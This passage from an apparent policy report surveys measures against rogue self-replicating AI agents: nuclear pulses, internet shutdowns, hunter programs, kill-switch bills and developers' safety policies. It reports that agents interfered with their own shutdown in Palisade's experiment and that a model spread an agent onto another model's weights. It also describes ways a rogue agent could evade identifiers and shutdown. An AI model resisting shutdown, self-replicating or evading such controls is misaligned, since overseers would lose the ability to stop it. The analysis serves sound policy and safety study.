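An agent may also interfere with its own shutdown, as some did in Palisade's experiment with maths problems. Developers can prevent this by keeping the switch on a machine the agent can't reach, but only if they control the machines the agent runs on. The advantages of software, which are large on a developer's servers, therefore nearly disappear on hijacked televisions.

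### Nuclear pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter programs

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer, who works at the American research organisation RAND, left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would be better whenever officials knew where the AI was running.

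The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates a voltage in wires:

*voltage = field strength × length of wire*

At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a wire one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce this to 50 volts. Data centres may therefore be better protected than the homes around them.

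One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

*15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150*

The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover. They could wreck power grids on which people depend, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and strike back. An AI that survived would face people who had lost much of their equipment.

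Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly, but it would disrupt finance, emergency services and industry. Vermeer examines three methods:

- Large network operators could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these operators are outside the United States.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers, the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
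- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are over a thousand such buildings and about 600 cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 buildings and some key cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest could find other routes.

All three methods would slow the AI's spread without deleting any copy. People would also have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

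Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs. "Digital vermin" would spread through networks and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, while "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. Such programs would need strong hacking skills, and people would have to stay in control of them. Vermeer suspects these requirements conflict, because tight restrictions could make a hunter too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

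The hunter would have a great advantage because its owners could run it in data centres, while the rogue AI might have only scattered stolen devices. Even hundreds of thousands of hijacked TV boxes would have far less computing power than a single large data centre.

A simple version of this idea went wrong in 2003, when somebody released the Welchia worm. It deleted another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and tried to install the missing security patch, but its traffic overloaded networks and disrupted companies, including Air Canada.

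Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, although programs that hunt the AI are the most promising. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. His scenario is extreme because the AI can function without people to maintain its machines. Repairs and traffic filters would make far more sense against a slow worm on television boxes.

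Officials would also have to know that AI agents were the cause. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played American security officials responding to a global cyberattack, and one of their main needs was to work out who was behind it. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, set about a week later. If the number of agents doubled daily, it would grow 128-fold in that week.

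### Laws and proposals at the end of 2026

Few of the rules below were binding at the end of 2026, and those that were mostly cover companies that run or develop models.

| Measure | Status | Which agents it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: a way to stop high-risk systems | Law, but this duty did not yet apply | Those with a known operator, in uses such as hiring |
| EU AI Act: duty to assess and reduce the largest risks | Binding since August 2025 | Those on the most powerful models, including open-weight ones, mainly through precautions by the developer |
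| California's SB 53: safety plans and incident reports | Binding | Those on large developers' models, with no general duty to shut them down |
| American warrants to delete malicious programs | In use | Those on hijacked machines in the United States |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Those on developers' servers and customers' agents |
| Identifiers for agents | Proposals and voluntary standards | Customers' agents and some on rented computers |
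| Identity checks by cloud companies | American proposal of 2024 | Those on rented computers |
| Chips that need a licence | Proposal | Those in data centres |
| Singapore Consensus | Advice | Any whose developers and operators follow it |

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, comes closest to a general shutdown requirement. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would have to be able to block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual abilities and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order these steps if, for example, a model sabotaged a shutdown, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or unintentionally caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself and preserve the weights and records for investigators.

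Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill was still in committee on 26 November. Under the bill, a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million from outside users in the previous year, and an open-weight model running on hijacked machines has no such operator.

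The bill might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, more than three times as long as that attack lasted.

Other proposals are less developed. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms by 16 November (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*), but his order imposes no shutdown requirements on developers. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is still unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut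 off and when using it would be justified.

Governments also have older powers. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act say the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. American judges can also let the FBI delete malicious programs from hijacked machines without first asking each owner. The FBI announced in January 2024 that it had done this on hundreds of small office and home routers. The same method could remove an agent from American televisions, but not from televisions abroad.

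An identifier would tie an agent's actions to a person or company, somewhat like a car's number plate. The Singapore Consensus includes traceable identity and interruptibility among its ten principles for managing agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, but it describes itself as "not a policy document" and is not binding. A rogue agent could leave out its identifier or steal another agent's. Identifiers would still help if banks and cloud companies refused to deal with agents that had none.

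Cloud companies could also check who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. Such checks would make it harder for an agent to rent a server under a false name, but they would not stop one that used a stolen account or a provider in a country without such a rule.

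The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence. If licences expired regularly, a stolen server would eventually stop working, even if nobody knew where it was. But the countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate, and older chips and television boxes would keep working without a licence.

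### Self-replication in developers' safety policies

Leading developers publish policies that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. Under Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, the ability to replicate and survive independently was a threshold for stricter safeguards. In 2024, the company reduced it to a checkpoint, which requires further assessment but not automatically those safeguards. The website Live in the Future reports that version 3.0, from February 2026, removed self-replication from the thresholds entirely.

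OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved self-replication to a list of research topics. The ability to replicate therefore does not by itself subject a model to stricter conditions before release. These policies are also voluntary, so a company can rewrite them.

A reasonable argument supports the change. METR doubted that mass replication would be central to a loss of control. Much of what an agent needs to spread is hacking skill, which the policies address separately. Anthropic's warning in October 2026 also concerned small open-weight models, many of which come from other companies. A threshold for Claude would not restrict those models.

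A closed model's skills could still matter, because the model can spread an agent that runs on another model's weights, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Qwen in Palisade's tests. A threshold based only on whether Claude could copy its own weights would have missed this.
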